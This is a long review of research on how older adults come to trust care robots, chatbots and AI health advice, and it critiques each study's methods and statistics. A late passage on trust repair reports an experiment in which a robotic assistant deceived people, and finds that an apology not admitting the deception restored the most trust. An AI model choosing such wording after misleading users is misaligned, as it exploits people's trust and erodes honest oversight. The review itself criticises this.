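The survey provides little evidence about old age because only 26 participants were 62 or older, compared with 123 under 30. Trust in a robot's advice did not differ significantly between generations (p = 0.68), but the survey could have missed a modest difference. If individual answers typically vary by about a point, the margin of error for comparing these two groups is about 0.4 points either way. The oldest group found robots much less scary than the youngest did (an average of 2.27 versus 3.51), but was not measurably more trusting.

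The average score for accepting a robot's help with managing medication was 2.92, just below the midpoint, compared with 4.19 for cleaning the house. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists managing medication among the tasks for which people accept a robot's help.

### Relatives and other people

A man who cannot inspect his robot's sensor may go by what other people think of it. Li and Wei (2025), in *Factors influencing older adults’ adoption of AI voice assistants*, surveyed 413 people aged 60 and over from two retirement communities in Shanxi, a province in northern China. They fitted an extended UTAUT model with these standardised coefficients:

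| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Social influence to trust | 0.454 |
| Trust to intention to use | 0.232 |
| Social influence directly to intention | 0.098 (not significant) |
| Facilitating conditions to intention | 0.270 |
| Performance expectancy to intention | 0.229 |
| Effort expectancy to intention | −0.145 |
| Intention to reported use | 0.281 |

The indirect effect of social influence through trust is 0.454 × 0.232 = 0.11, about the same size as the direct effect. If the model has the causal directions right, other people's approval makes an assistant seem more trustworthy, and this accounts for about half of the association between approval and wanting to use the assistant. The good fit that Li and Wei report is for their measurement model, so it supports the grouping of the items but not the causal directions.

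The scale labelled "trust" measures perceived trustworthiness. Its published items cover whether the assistant answers accurately, protects private information, and is friendly, caring and patient, which roughly matches ability, integrity and benevolence.

Participants' trust correlated more strongly with social influence (0.38) than with their own experience of the assistant (0.26), which covered how well it understood their speech and how relevant its answers were. A standard test for comparing two correlations gives p ≈ 0.02, so the difference is probably not chance. This is worrying for calibration because a person's own experience contains some information about performance, while a neighbour's enthusiasm may contain none. Li and Wei's model includes no path from experience to trust, so it cannot measure how much good or bad service changes trust.

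Only one of the four social-influence items behind the 0.454 mentions family and friends, so the figure should not be read as a daughter's influence. The other three items concern advertising, keeping up with a trend, and the belief that people who use voice assistants are good with technology. Practical help from family and community staff is counted separately, under facilitating conditions. Still, the survey of service robots by Kraus and colleagues also suggests that social influence affects trust, so the daughter should consider what she has said about the robot. If she told her father that it never makes mistakes, she may have raised his trust without improving the robot. She can use the same influence to tell him what the sensor misses.

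Relatives can also affect trust when a robot replaces some of their care. Shareef and colleagues surveyed older people in Bangladesh who live with their families and rely on them for help with daily routines and health care. The survey covered home automation, including alarm clocks and vacuum cleaners as well as robots. In their structural equation model, trust depended on whether people expected to be able to use the technology and whether they felt cared for, and trust was in turn important for their intention to accept automation. A father whose daughter stops calling because he has a robot might come to distrust it even if it manages his pills well.

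### Experience and skill

Older people often doubt their own ability with technology. *Interacting with chatbots later in life* (2023) cites research in which older people considered themselves too old to learn and felt more helpless after earlier failures. This doubt can reasonably lower their trust in a system that works well, because someone who expects to press the wrong button has reason to think the system will not help them.

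Doubt about one's own memory should instead increase reliance on the robot, as self-doubt did among the machine operators Lee and See describe. The man in the kitchen may have both kinds of doubt. He could be nervous about operating the robot and still follow every reminder because he trusts his memory even less.

The wording of the Shanxi survey makes its result on ease of use impossible to interpret. During a pilot, Li and Wei replaced the statement that learning to use the assistant takes some effort with one that it is easy. The final items all describe ease or confidence, yet Li and Wei still interpret a high score as greater effort. Taken literally, the coefficient of −0.145 means that people who found the assistant easier were less keen to use it. Either Li and Wei reversed the scores without mentioning it in the paper, or the finding is the opposite of the one they reported.

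Skilled users have a different problem. Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, surveyed 860 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had already consulted generative AI about their health without help. More than half were 65 or younger, and all described themselves as at least basically proficient with phones and computers. The model divides what people do with AI health information into five stages, each with its own association with how often they consult AI and with the quality of their health decisions:

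| Stage | Example of what people agreed with | Association with consulting AI | Association with decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Looking for the points that concern their own health | 0.466 | 0.256 |
| Perception | Finding the answers clear and professional | 0.357 | 0.135 |
| Discernment | Considering whether dubious advice is scientifically valid | 0.405 | 0.098 |
| Trust | Thinking AI a reliable assistant when they are unsure | 0.413 | 0.187 |
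| Reliance | Following AI when it contradicts their own experience | 0.451 | 0.225 |

Reliance on the AI is more than twice as strongly associated with decision quality as discernment is. This could be read to mean that older people make better decisions when they follow the AI than when they question it.

This odd result comes from how the questionnaire measured decision quality. Chen and colleagues asked people whether their health had improved after following the AI's recommendations, whether they felt confident about their choices, and whether AI helped them avoid false health claims. No doctor assessed the decisions. The man who ate bromide instead of salt might well have rated his decision highly until he became ill.

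A second analysis, which looked for combinations of answers that went with high decision quality, has the same weakness. In one of the seven combinations, people found the AI convincing, trusted it and relied on it, but paid little attention to the details, seldom questioned them and had little wish to decide for themselves. They did, however, recognise that AI tends to tell people what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues count this combination as a route to high-quality decisions, but it could equally describe someone who over-trusts a chatbot and is happy with the result.

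### The belief that machines do not err

Chen and colleagues measured the opposite of belief in machine perfection by asking people whether they knew that AI can make mistakes and that eloquent answers may be false. People with more of this knowledge tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.36) and rely on it more (0.31), although they should have relied on it less if the knowledge made them careful.

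One possible reason is that some people give high ratings to every statement. That might also explain why discernment and reliance correlated positively (0.32), since probing the AI's reliability and thinking checking unnecessary seem hard to combine. Another possible reason is that people who consult AI often do more of everything with it, including questioning it and obeying it. Either way, the father may agree that robots can be wrong and still not check what they tell him, so his daughter needs to see whether he looks in the pillbox.

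The median scores were further apart than the correlations suggest. Trust and reliance both had a median of 5.3, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, but the medians for discernment and awareness of AI's limits were only 2.5 and 2.3. Taken at face value, these scores describe confident users who rarely check AI's output. They should be read with some caution, though, because the median for health autonomy was also 2.5, and that scale includes the statement that people should make the decisions about their own bodies, which most people in their sixties would probably agree with.

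Some older people may like a machine that makes mistakes. According to Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues' summary, Giorgi and colleagues found that older adults put more trust in robots that seemed intelligent but also valued some imperfection, which made the robots seem more authentic. The perfect automation schema, by contrast, predicts that people will judge errors harshly. Liking imperfection may do no harm when the machine is a companion, but a user who finds a pill reminder's mistakes endearing may not report them.

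### Health, loneliness and the Ami Chat study

The fullest evidence on companionship comes from Singapore, where W. Quin Yow and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built Ami Chat, a companion chatbot that runs on a large language model. Users speak to it instead of typing, the buttons are large, and a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman answers in short, colloquial phrases (Asia Research News, *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*). The researchers invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 who lived in the community to try it in a single session, then asked about their attitudes and whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life. They published the results in *Innovation in Aging* (Asian Scientist, *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human*, 2026).

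Yow's team started from the Senior Technology Acceptance Model, which relates older people's adoption of technology to factors such as ease of use and health. They added three measures of the social side of the conversation:

- Anthropomorphism is how human-like the chatbot seems.
- Authenticity is how genuine and responsive it feels.
- Social interaction intensity is how closely the exchange resembles a talk with a friend.

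The acceptance factors explained 26% of the variation in people's willingness to use the chatbot, and the social measures explained a further 27%. The total of 53% is high for a questionnaire, but nearly half of the variation remains unexplained. The two sets of factors may overlap, since people who feel confident with a chatbot may also feel closer to it. The acceptance factors were entered first, so their 26% includes everything the two sets explain jointly, while the 27% is only what the social measures add. The similar percentages therefore do not show that the two sets matter equally.

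Participants were most willing to use Ami Chat if they felt confident and supported in using it, if it seemed authentic, and if the conversation felt close and reciprocal. The three social measures did not include trust. Authenticity is the most similar to trust, because a chatbot that seems genuine may also seem honest or well-meaning. But a person can find a chatbot genuine and still doubt what it says about medicines.

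People who rated their health as worse were more willing to use the chatbot. Asia Research News reports that this was mainly linked to difficulty concentrating and lower satisfaction with life. Yow suggests that less satisfied people may be more motivated to seek conversation or support. People who have trouble concentrating are also less likely to notice a wrong answer, so those most drawn to a companion may be among the least able to check its answers.

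Loneliness may have the same effect, and companies could profit if it does. Zou and Huang (2026), in *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, describe AI characters on short-video platforms that address older viewers as family and mix affection with product recommendations. A lonely viewer could lose money by believing that such a character means well.

### Human-like or close

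Yow's team also found that people who saw Ami Chat as more human-like were less willing to use it, once the analysis accounted for the closeness of the conversation. Asian Scientist reports the result without mentioning this adjustment, which makes it seem that older people simply dislike human-like chatbots.

An earlier pilot shows why the condition matters. Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, had 32 people with an average age of 72 talk with Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. In predicting willingness to use it, the coefficient was 1.30 for closeness and −0.65 for human-likeness. Suppose that these are standardised coefficients from a regression with only these two predictors, and call the correlation between the predictors ρ. Then:

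correlation of human-likeness with willingness = −0.65 + 1.30ρ

share of variation explained = 1.30² + 0.65² − (2 × 1.30 × 0.65 × ρ) = 2.11 − 1.69ρ

No model can explain more than 100% of the variation, so ρ must be at least 0.66. At that value, the correlation between human-likeness and willingness is −0.65 + (1.30 × 0.66) = 0.21, and it rises with ρ. Under these assumptions, people who found the chatbot more human-like were more willing to use it overall. The negative coefficient appears only when comparing people who felt equally close to it. Other predictors in the regression would change these figures, and with 32 participants the coefficients are very uncertain.

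Yow reasonably concludes that people may want chatbots that interact well but do not pretend to be people. But if the features that make a chatbot seem human also make conversation feel close, designers who remove them could reduce willingness overall. The survey cannot show what would happen, because everyone talked with the same Ami Chat.

Studies of appearance, by contrast, found some preference for human-like designs. In the Portuguese survey, 45% of the oldest group chose Nadine, the most human-looking of six robots, to help with daily activities, compared with 25% of those under 30. *Why should I use social chatbots?* (Rüth and Eifler, 2026) also found slightly higher intention to use more human-like chatbots, although its experiment concerned potential users in general rather than older people. These results may differ from the Singapore study's because people choosing from a set of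 robots mainly judge looks, whereas people who have just talked with a chatbot can also judge whether it seems to be posing as a person.

### Culture and language

Trust averaged 3.27 out of 5 in Shanxi and 2.55 in Portugal, but the difference could come from the machine, the wording of the questions or the participants' ages as easily as from culture. The participants in Shanxi rated voice assistants on several qualities. The Portuguese participants, many of them students, answered one question about trusting the advice of a robot that most had never encountered.

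The Bangladeshi survey has a similar problem. Shareef and colleagues based it partly on earlier work in Canada, and they expected emotional ties and family benefits to matter more in Bangladesh, where relatives usually provide care. But the Canadian participants lived in care homes, apart from their families, so any difference between the two groups could reflect living arrangements rather than nationality.

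Studies in which older people meet robots have found reasons for trust and acceptance that a standard questionnaire would miss. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues describe one by Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in which older people in Pakistan compared three robots. They generally considered the humanoid Nao more trustworthy and socially appropriate than the others, but their acceptance also depended on whether a robot spoke Urdu and respected their religion. Research on conversational robots for dementia care in India likewise found a need for suitable language and attention to how families make decisions together. None of the UTAUT items used in Shanxi covers joint family decisions, although one covers whether the assistant understands the user's accent.

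Language affects how well a robot performs as well as how trustworthy it seems. If a robot often misunderstands a man's dialect, his low trust may be accurate. A carer who attributes it to culture or old age would then try to change his attitude when the problem is the robot's speech recognition.

### Wanting a system and being right to trust it

Most of these models predict the intention to use a system, which is a weak guide to use. Li and Wei's coefficient of 0.281 between intention and reported use means that intention accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported use (0.281² = 0.08). Trust's indirect association with reported use, through intention, is only 0.07 (0.232 × 0.281). Their intention items include thinking that voice assistants are a good idea and make life more convenient, which someone could believe without planning to use one. The Singapore researchers acknowledge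 that intention after a single session does not prove lasting use and plan to follow older people for longer.

Even with a more accurate prediction of use, the daughter would not know whether her father's trust is deserved. None of the surveys in Shanxi, Lisbon or Singapore, nor the one of AI health advice, compared people's trust with how often the system was right. Their coefficients could not reveal a mismatch between trust and accuracy anyway, because correlations do not depend on the average level of trust. If everyone's trust score were two points higher, every correlation and standardised coefficient would stay the same, even though the group might have moved from under-trust to over-trust.

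The samples also leave out most of the people whose trust matters most in care:

| Survey | Who answered | Who was largely or entirely missing |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Wei | Residents of two retirement communities | People with severe heart, lung or neurological disease, kidney failure or complications of diabetes, whom medical staff screened out |
| Chen and colleagues | People who consult AI on their own | Anyone who needs help to use it |
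| Yow's team | People aged 60 to 89 living in the community | Care-home residents |
| Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues | Adults of all ages, mostly under 30 | Older people, apart from 26 |
| Shareef and colleagues | Older people who live with relatives and have their help | Older people who live alone |

The researchers in Shanxi screened participants to make sure they were fit enough to take part, but this also excluded many people who take several medicines a day and would have the most use for a reminder. The Bangladeshi participants probably most resemble the dependent users of care robots because they rely on relatives for daily tasks, though this does not mean they have memory loss.

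Memory loss could change how these factors affect trust. A person with a good memory can weigh a neighbour's praise against a month of his own experience. For someone who forgets most of that month, a daughter's opinion and the robot's manner may influence trust more than they did for anyone in Shanxi. To test this, researchers would need to survey people with dementia soon after they use a system, record how well it performed for them, and note what their carers had told them about it.

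## Testing which features of the robot change trust

To learn whether a friendlier voice would make her father trust his robot more, or whether a mistake would make him trust it less, the daughter needs experiments in which people meet different versions of a robot. A survey cannot show this if everyone in it has used the same system.

### Changing one thing at a time

Random assignment evens out differences between people, but the versions of the robot must also differ only in the feature being tested. If a warm-voiced robot also talks for longer than a flat-voiced one, nobody can tell whether the warmth or the extra talk raised trust.

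Researchers can test two features together by building every combination of them. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to do this online with a simulated warehouse robot that makes a slight or serious mistake and then gives an ordinary or humorous apology. Each participant will see only one of the four versions. Comparing the two apologies at each level of severity will show whether the effect of humour depends on how bad the mistake was. The researchers expect the humorous apology to help after a slight mistake, but to lose its advantage or backfire after a serious one.

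To study an error, researchers should measure trust both before and after it, because a person who rates the robot three out of five afterwards may have started at three or at five. Trust can also drift without any error, as the novelty wears off or people get tired. A second group should therefore spend the same time with a robot that makes no mistakes:

effect of the error = (change in trust with the error) − (change in trust without it)

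If trust falls by 0.8 points in a group that sees the robot make an error and by 0.2 points in a group that does not, the error accounts for 0.6 points of the fall. Experiments on care robots often lack either a measurement of trust before the error or the group that sees no error.

### Designs for frail participants

In a between-subjects design, each person meets one version of the robot. In a within-subjects design, each person meets all of them and serves as their own comparison. The second needs far fewer people, because someone who gives generous ratings will give them to both versions. If σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings and ρ is the correlation between a person's ratings of the two versions, the variance of the difference between the two averages is:

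- 2σ²/n with n different people in each group
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n with the same n people in both conditions

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers need about 128 people for the first design and, if ρ is 0.5, about 34 for the second.

*Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions* (Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) used a within-subjects design, partly because older people are hard to recruit. The 23 participants, aged 60 to 80, played a mental game with two robots at once. One robot answered accurately and corrected the other, which kept making mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more, although some took human-like mistakes as a sign of intelligence. This set-up made errors unusually easy to notice, because someone using a single robot at home has no second robot to point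 them out. The study also excluded anyone with a known history of cognitive decline.

Meeting two versions also takes longer, and a frail person may be tired by the time they meet the second. Someone who has seen one robot fail may be wary of the next. Randomizing the order spreads these effects evenly across the versions but does not remove them. A person with memory loss may not remember the first version well enough to compare it with the second.

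For a feature such as voice, a reasonable design would therefore have each frail participant try both versions in random order, in short sessions on separate days, and answer one plain question about trust right after each session. Errors are harder to study this way because a participant who has seen one can't go back to not having seen it. Researchers could instead give everyone an error-free session, then randomly choose who encounters an error in the next one. This provides a baseline measurement and a comparison group, but it needs more participants.

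If participants have memory loss, staged errors should not involve pills, even fake ones. In one experiment with supplements, the researchers told people not to swallow anything, but someone with memory loss might forget that instruction. A robot that announces the wrong television programme would be safer. Participants may also forget being told afterwards that the error was deliberate, so the robot should not be one they depend on at home.

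### Performance in the early meta-analyses

For years, the standard reference on what affects trust in robots was *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). It divided the possible influences into those of the robot, the person and the environment, and pooled results published between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers provided correlations:

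| Factor | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 |
| Robot's performance, such as reliability and false alarms | 0.34 |
| Environment, such as the task and the team | 0.11 |
| Person, such as ability and personality | 0.09 |

The robot's performance was more strongly related to trust than its other attributes, such as its personality or how human-like it was. The intervals for characteristics of the person and the environment both included zero. In the eleven papers that contained experiments, researchers' changes shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations.

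This is encouraging for calibration, but a correlation of 0.34 means performance accounted for only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34² = 0.12). Hancock and colleagues were also thinking mainly of soldiers and military robots, and they warned that the results came from few studies and might change.

Hancock and a partly different team updated the 2011 analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They kept the three groups of factors and found significant influences on trust in each, including the characteristics of the person. The weak result for personal characteristics in 2011 is therefore no reason to ignore differences between users.

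### Warmth and errors with medication

In *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, a review of technology for older people, Masala and Giorgi (2025) report that older adults in one experiment liked a sociable robot but trusted it significantly less when it made an error with medication. The experiment seems to show that a pleasant manner does not make up for mistakes, and Masala and Giorgi conclude that reliability matters more than sociability in sensitive tasks.

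The original experiment provides much weaker evidence. *Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022), a pilot study that both reviewers worked on, tested 17 people with an average age of 73, two of whom were 60 or younger. Each sat in a laboratory that resembled a living room while Nao, a small humanoid robot, told them which supplement to take. The blue pill was for daytime and the red one for night.

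The warm version of Nao offered a handshake, spoke kindly and responded to the person's facial expression. The cold version was polite and impersonal. In half of the four conditions, Nao recommended the red pill for daytime, asked whether that was clear, then apologised and corrected itself. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | No error | Error |
|---|---|---|
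| Warm robot | 4.11 (3 people) | 3.12 (4 people) |
| Cold robot | 3.33 (4 people) | 3.11 (6 people) |

Average trust was 3.67 without an error and 3.12 with one, a difference of 0.55. Giorgi and colleagues did not report a significance test for this difference. Their published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a point and a half to a small rise. The original paper therefore does not support the review's use of the word "significantly".

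It is even less certain that warmth helps only when the robot makes no mistakes. Warmth added 0.78 points when the robot made no error and 0.01 when it made one, but three people produced the high score behind the first figure. The difference between the two effects has a margin of error of nearly two points.

The evidence that people liked the warm robot is similarly weak. Two judges watched the recordings and rated attitudes to the warm robot as positive in two of three people without an error and two of four with one. The error seemed to improve attitudes to the cold robot, which were positive in three of six people with the error and one of four without it. One person behaving differently would have changed any of these comparisons considerably.

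The warm and cold robots also differed in several ways at once. The warm robot apologised more fully, with a hand on its chest and a slight bow, and expressed regret again at the end. The experiment therefore compared styles of apology as well as warm and cold manners, and no version made an error without apologising. Only three of the seven people who met the warm robot shook its hand. One of the others said people don't touch each other in times of Covid.

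Even a larger study of this type would provide little evidence about the kitchen. The researchers had told participants which pill was which, the cups carried labels, and the robot corrected itself within moments. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to an error once they have noticed it, but the man's greatest difficulty is noticing errors.

Masala and Giorgi also describe an experiment in which a robot advised older adults about mild drugs, either by giving information about supplements or by recommending one. Trust stayed about the same with both kinds of advice. When the robot moved on to medicines for more serious conditions, people who had received only information trusted it less, while those who had received recommendations continued to trust it. The reviewers suggest that recommendations make a robot seem more expert. If so, the man might trust a robot's advice on painkillers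 because it confidently picked a vitamin for him, even though that choice doesn't show that the robot has any information about his kidneys.

### Errors in physical help

*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) tested how a robot's errors during physical assistance affect trust. Most people would expect to notice these errors more easily than a wrong reminder. The participants were ten younger adults at a university (median age 26) and nine older adults at an independent living facility (median age 83). The feeding robot Obi offered each person food nine times. The first three attempts went well. The next six included three planned errors, such as scooping up nothing, tilting the spoon out of reach or dropping food on the person. Younger participants also had a Stretch RE1 robot wipe shaving cream off a leg nine times, with errors in the last six attempts.

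After every three attempts, participants rated seven statements, most about the robot's reliability and competence. The ratings therefore describe perceived ability more than trust. The younger group's ratings of the feeding robot fell after the first errors and stayed low. Their ratings of the bathing robot also fell, but almost returned to the starting level while the errors continued. The older group's ratings of the feeding robot did not change significantly.

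Wald and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the changes in the two groups directly. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ, so this is not evidence that older people forgive robots more readily. With nine people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. The comparison between the two groups has the same chance only if their average changes differ by about 1.4 standard deviations.

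The older participants may also not have recognised the errors as errors. When asked whether the robot had performed as they expected, only four of the nine mentioned a mistake, compared with eight of the nine younger participants whose answers the researchers could transcribe. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Some of the older participants may have missed the errors, while others may have noticed them but expected no better, since none of them had used a robot before. Those who missed the errors would need a carer's help to notice the next one, but those who expected them may already have a realistic view of the robot.

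When participants talked about using or buying the robot, 83% of the older group's statements concerned something other than its performance, such as human contact or whether a proud friend would accept it, compared with 52% of the younger group's. Three older people said they would accept the robot only to relieve a human carer or when no carer was available. Wald and colleagues suggest that this focus on other concerns is why errors had little effect on the older group's trust.

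That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The questions were about whether people would welcome or buy the robot, which encourages remarks about cost and companionship. Someone can prefer a human carer for the conversation and still judge accurately how well the robot aims a spoon.

The groups differed in more than age. Half of the younger participants had worked with robots before. The younger participants sat in a hospital bed, while the older participants sat in a lounge chair and had been able to watch a demonstration before signing up. Because people cannot be randomly assigned to an age, a study of age has to match the groups on such things as closely as possible. The study also had no group that used the robots without errors, so it is hard to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of getting used to the robots.

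None of the participants needed a robot to feed them. Wald and colleagues cite an earlier study of people with motor impairments, who preferred a feeding robot to make no mistakes but were willing to accept errors up to 30% of the time. They could accept those errors without trusting the robot, however.

### Human-likeness, face and voice

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost human and suddenly seem eerie. People warm to them again only when the resemblance is nearly perfect. Researchers call this dip the uncanny valley. If people also trust eerie robots less, a care robot with a nearly human face might lose their trust for a reason unrelated to how well it works.

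Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies, 41 of which tested whether the uncanny valley affects trust or a related measure, such as the intention to use a robot. Seventeen reported a direct effect, and 24 reported an effect that depended on other factors or operated through them. Ten of these studies reported both kinds of effect, and another ten found no effect. The reviewers conclude that eeriness can reduce trust, but that the effect often depends on the user, the task and the robot, and that the findings are too inconsistent to say exactly when it occurs.

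Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only looked at images, watched videos or read transcripts. In one of the most careful of these, Mathur and Reichling (2016) showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much of $100 in virtual money they would entrust to each. People had only the face to judge by, and the amounts dipped for faces that looked almost human.

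The longer people interact with a robot, the more they have to judge it by. Paetzel and Castellano (2019) altered a robot's face to make it unsettling and had 48 people play a guessing game with the robot. Participants felt less discomfort once the robot had introduced itself, and they rated it as more competent after the game. People's reactions to a picture of a robot may therefore overstate the effect its face would have after a week in their home.

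The trust people report can also differ from how they behave. Kulms and Kopp (2019), also cited in the review, found that participants reported more trust in a more human-like agent, but that the quality of its advice determined whether they followed it. Of the 53 studies reviewed, 46 relied entirely on what people said, and none measured trust through people's behaviour while they interacted with an actual agent.

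Other studies tested too few designs to find a valley. Detecting one requires at least three levels of human-likeness, and preferably five or more, but 19 studies used a limited range of designs, often only two, and four used a single one. If people trust a humanoid robot less than a box on wheels, that result alone doesn't show whether trust would recover with an even more human-like design. Alipour and colleagues also counted results as each research team interpreted them, so their totals include some weak claims.

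The effect of a robot's face on trust may also depend on the person's age. In an online survey by Tu and colleagues (2020), 255 people each rated 16 robot faces. Among those under 60, trust dipped for nearly human faces, but among people aged 60 to 87 it rose with human-likeness. If the same is true of robots that people meet in person, designers could raise older people's trust by making a robot's face more human, without improving its performance. The less favourable result with Ami Chat gives some reason to doubt that the survey finding carries over.

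Only two of the studies tested voice alone. In one, human-like synthetic voices seemed less eerie than artificial ones, so voice may not follow the pattern Mori proposed. Two other studies suggested that a mismatch, such as a realistic face with an artificial voice, can affect trust. A later experiment by Alimardani and colleagues (2024) found that such a mismatch changed how human an agent seemed but did not significantly affect trust. They thought the quality of the agent's recommendations mattered more.

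An agent's manner may have more influence than its realism. Dai and MacDorman (2021) had 441 people consult a virtual doctor shown at one of five levels of realism. The animated versions seemed eerier than the cartoon or the real person, but eeriness did not significantly reduce people's intention to follow the doctor's advice. A good bedside manner, with a friendly tone, empathy and eye contact, increased that intention. Patients who follow advice because of bedside manner are poorly protected, since a system with an excellent manner can still give bad advice.

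### Apologies and expressions after a failure

Researchers use the term trust repair for attempts to restore trust after a failure. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a combination of face and voice on 30 university students. A four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen fetched foam bricks for them and counted the bricks left in storage. After a success it showed a happy face and spoke a brief confirmation. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each step:

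| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the robot | 65.3 | |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the first task, the failure lowered students' trust by 19.5 points. Trust then rose by 8.6 points, so they regained 44% of what they had lost. In the second task, they regained 38%.

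On average, very little of this gain faded during the pause, but it faded quickly among the 12 students aged 18 to 24. The eight aged 25 to 30 kept their regained trust in both tasks. The ten over 30 gained less trust after successes, lost a lot after failures, and then regained some of it, with almost no change during the pause. These groups are too small for firm conclusions. The students' average age was 27, so "older" here means over 30, and the pause lasted only a short part of a single session. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long an apology would affect a 77-year-old man, or whether he would remember it the next day.

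It is also unclear how much the apology helped restore trust, because every student received one. Trust may recover by itself once the surprise of a failure has passed. Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot recovered without an apology, even though the robot kept making errors. To separate the effect of the apology from that of time, Naderi and colleagues would have needed a group that waited equally long and received no apology.

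The separate items in their questionnaire are more informative than the total. After the apology in the first task, ratings of the robot as friendly and communicative recovered to the high 70s, above where they had started. Ratings of its competence and consistency rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This is fairly sensible, since a sad face isn't evidence that the robot will bring the right brick next time. But a carer who saw only the overall score would overestimate how much trust in the robot's work had recovered.

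What a robot says after an error also affects trust. Ayoub, Kerr and Villing reviewed 46 studies of social and service robots in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. They found that the most effective way to repair trust after errors of reasoning is an apology in which the robot takes responsibility. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), denying the fault can leave trust lower than making no attempt to repair it. Promising to do better is risky because trust drops more sharply if the robot breaks the promise.

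Trust repair also becomes less effective as errors accumulate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot made repeated errors, and no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level. This is a useful safeguard for users who remember the earlier errors, since a robot that fails every week should not be able to regain their trust just by talking.

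Ayoub and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robotic assistant deceived people during an urgent simulated drive, then apologised in one of several ways. The apology that did not admit to deliberate deception limited the damage to trust most. Judging apologies by how much trust they restore can therefore favour the wrong one, because the least candid wording may leave users most willing to trust a system that has misled them.

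An apology can help calibrate trust if it includes information the user did not have. "I'm so sorry, please give me another chance" gives the user nothing to act on. If the robot instead tells him that its sensor missed the morning compartment of the box, he learns that the sensor can fail and that he should check the box himself. However, the robot can explain a fault only if it detects it, and it does not detect its most dangerous errors.

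### Which features carry information

A simple test for any feature is whether it would change if the robot started to perform badly. The number of correct reminders would fall, but a warm voice would sound the same if a sensor failed. A feature that raises trust without indicating how well the robot performs is a risk, because it raises trust in wrong reminders as much as in right ones.

| Feature | Effect on trust | Strength of evidence | Were vulnerable users tested? | Does it carry information about performance? |
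|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance | Raises it | Moderate: early meta-analysis and later experiments | Rarely; mostly healthy adults | Yes |
| Errors in reminders or advice | Probably lower it | Weak in older people: 17 participants, no significance test | No, healthy older adults | Yes, if the user notices them |
| Errors in physical help | Lower it in younger adults; unclear in older ones | Weak: 19 participants | Partly: nine residents of independent living, none dependent on the robot | Yes, if the user notices them |
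| Warm manner | May raise it; unclear after an error | Weak for care robots; one larger experiment with a virtual doctor | Only healthy older adults | No |
| Recommending instead of informing | May carry trust over to riskier advice | Weak: one experiment | Older adults, with mild drugs | No |
| Human-like appearance | Mixed; may dip when almost human | Many studies, mostly of images, with conflicting results | Older adults in one survey of faces; hardly any patients | No |
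| Human-like voice | Unclear | Weak: few studies | No | No |
| Sad face with an apology | Followed by partial recovery | Weak: 30 students, no group without an apology | No | No, unless the apology identifies the fault |
| Taking responsibility for an error | Restores some; less after repeated errors | Moderate: several experiments | Little sign of it | Partly: it confirms that the robot was wrong |
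| Promise to do better | May restore some; lowers it further if broken | Limited | Little sign of it | Not until the robot keeps it |

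## Finding out whether people rely too much or too little

To tell whether a person relies on a robot too much, a tester has to see what the person does when the robot is wrong. The tester can mix wrong advice with right advice, as long as the tester knows which is which and the person has some way to notice the mistakes. People who follow the wrong advice anyway are probably trusting the robot too much. If they have no way to notice the mistakes, the test shows very little, because following the advice may be the best choice available to them.

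The same test can detect under-trust by measuring how often people reject correct advice. Many people both reject correct advice and follow incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials and incorrect advice in the rest. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice (20.8/75) and followed about 61% of the incorrect advice (15.3/25). Richer interfaces did not help them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. With one interface, people accepted more of the correct advice than with another (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the incorrect advice (35.4% against 43.8%).

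### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known test of over-trust in robots uses a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), people saw how well a robot guided them to a meeting room, then chose whether to follow it out of the building.

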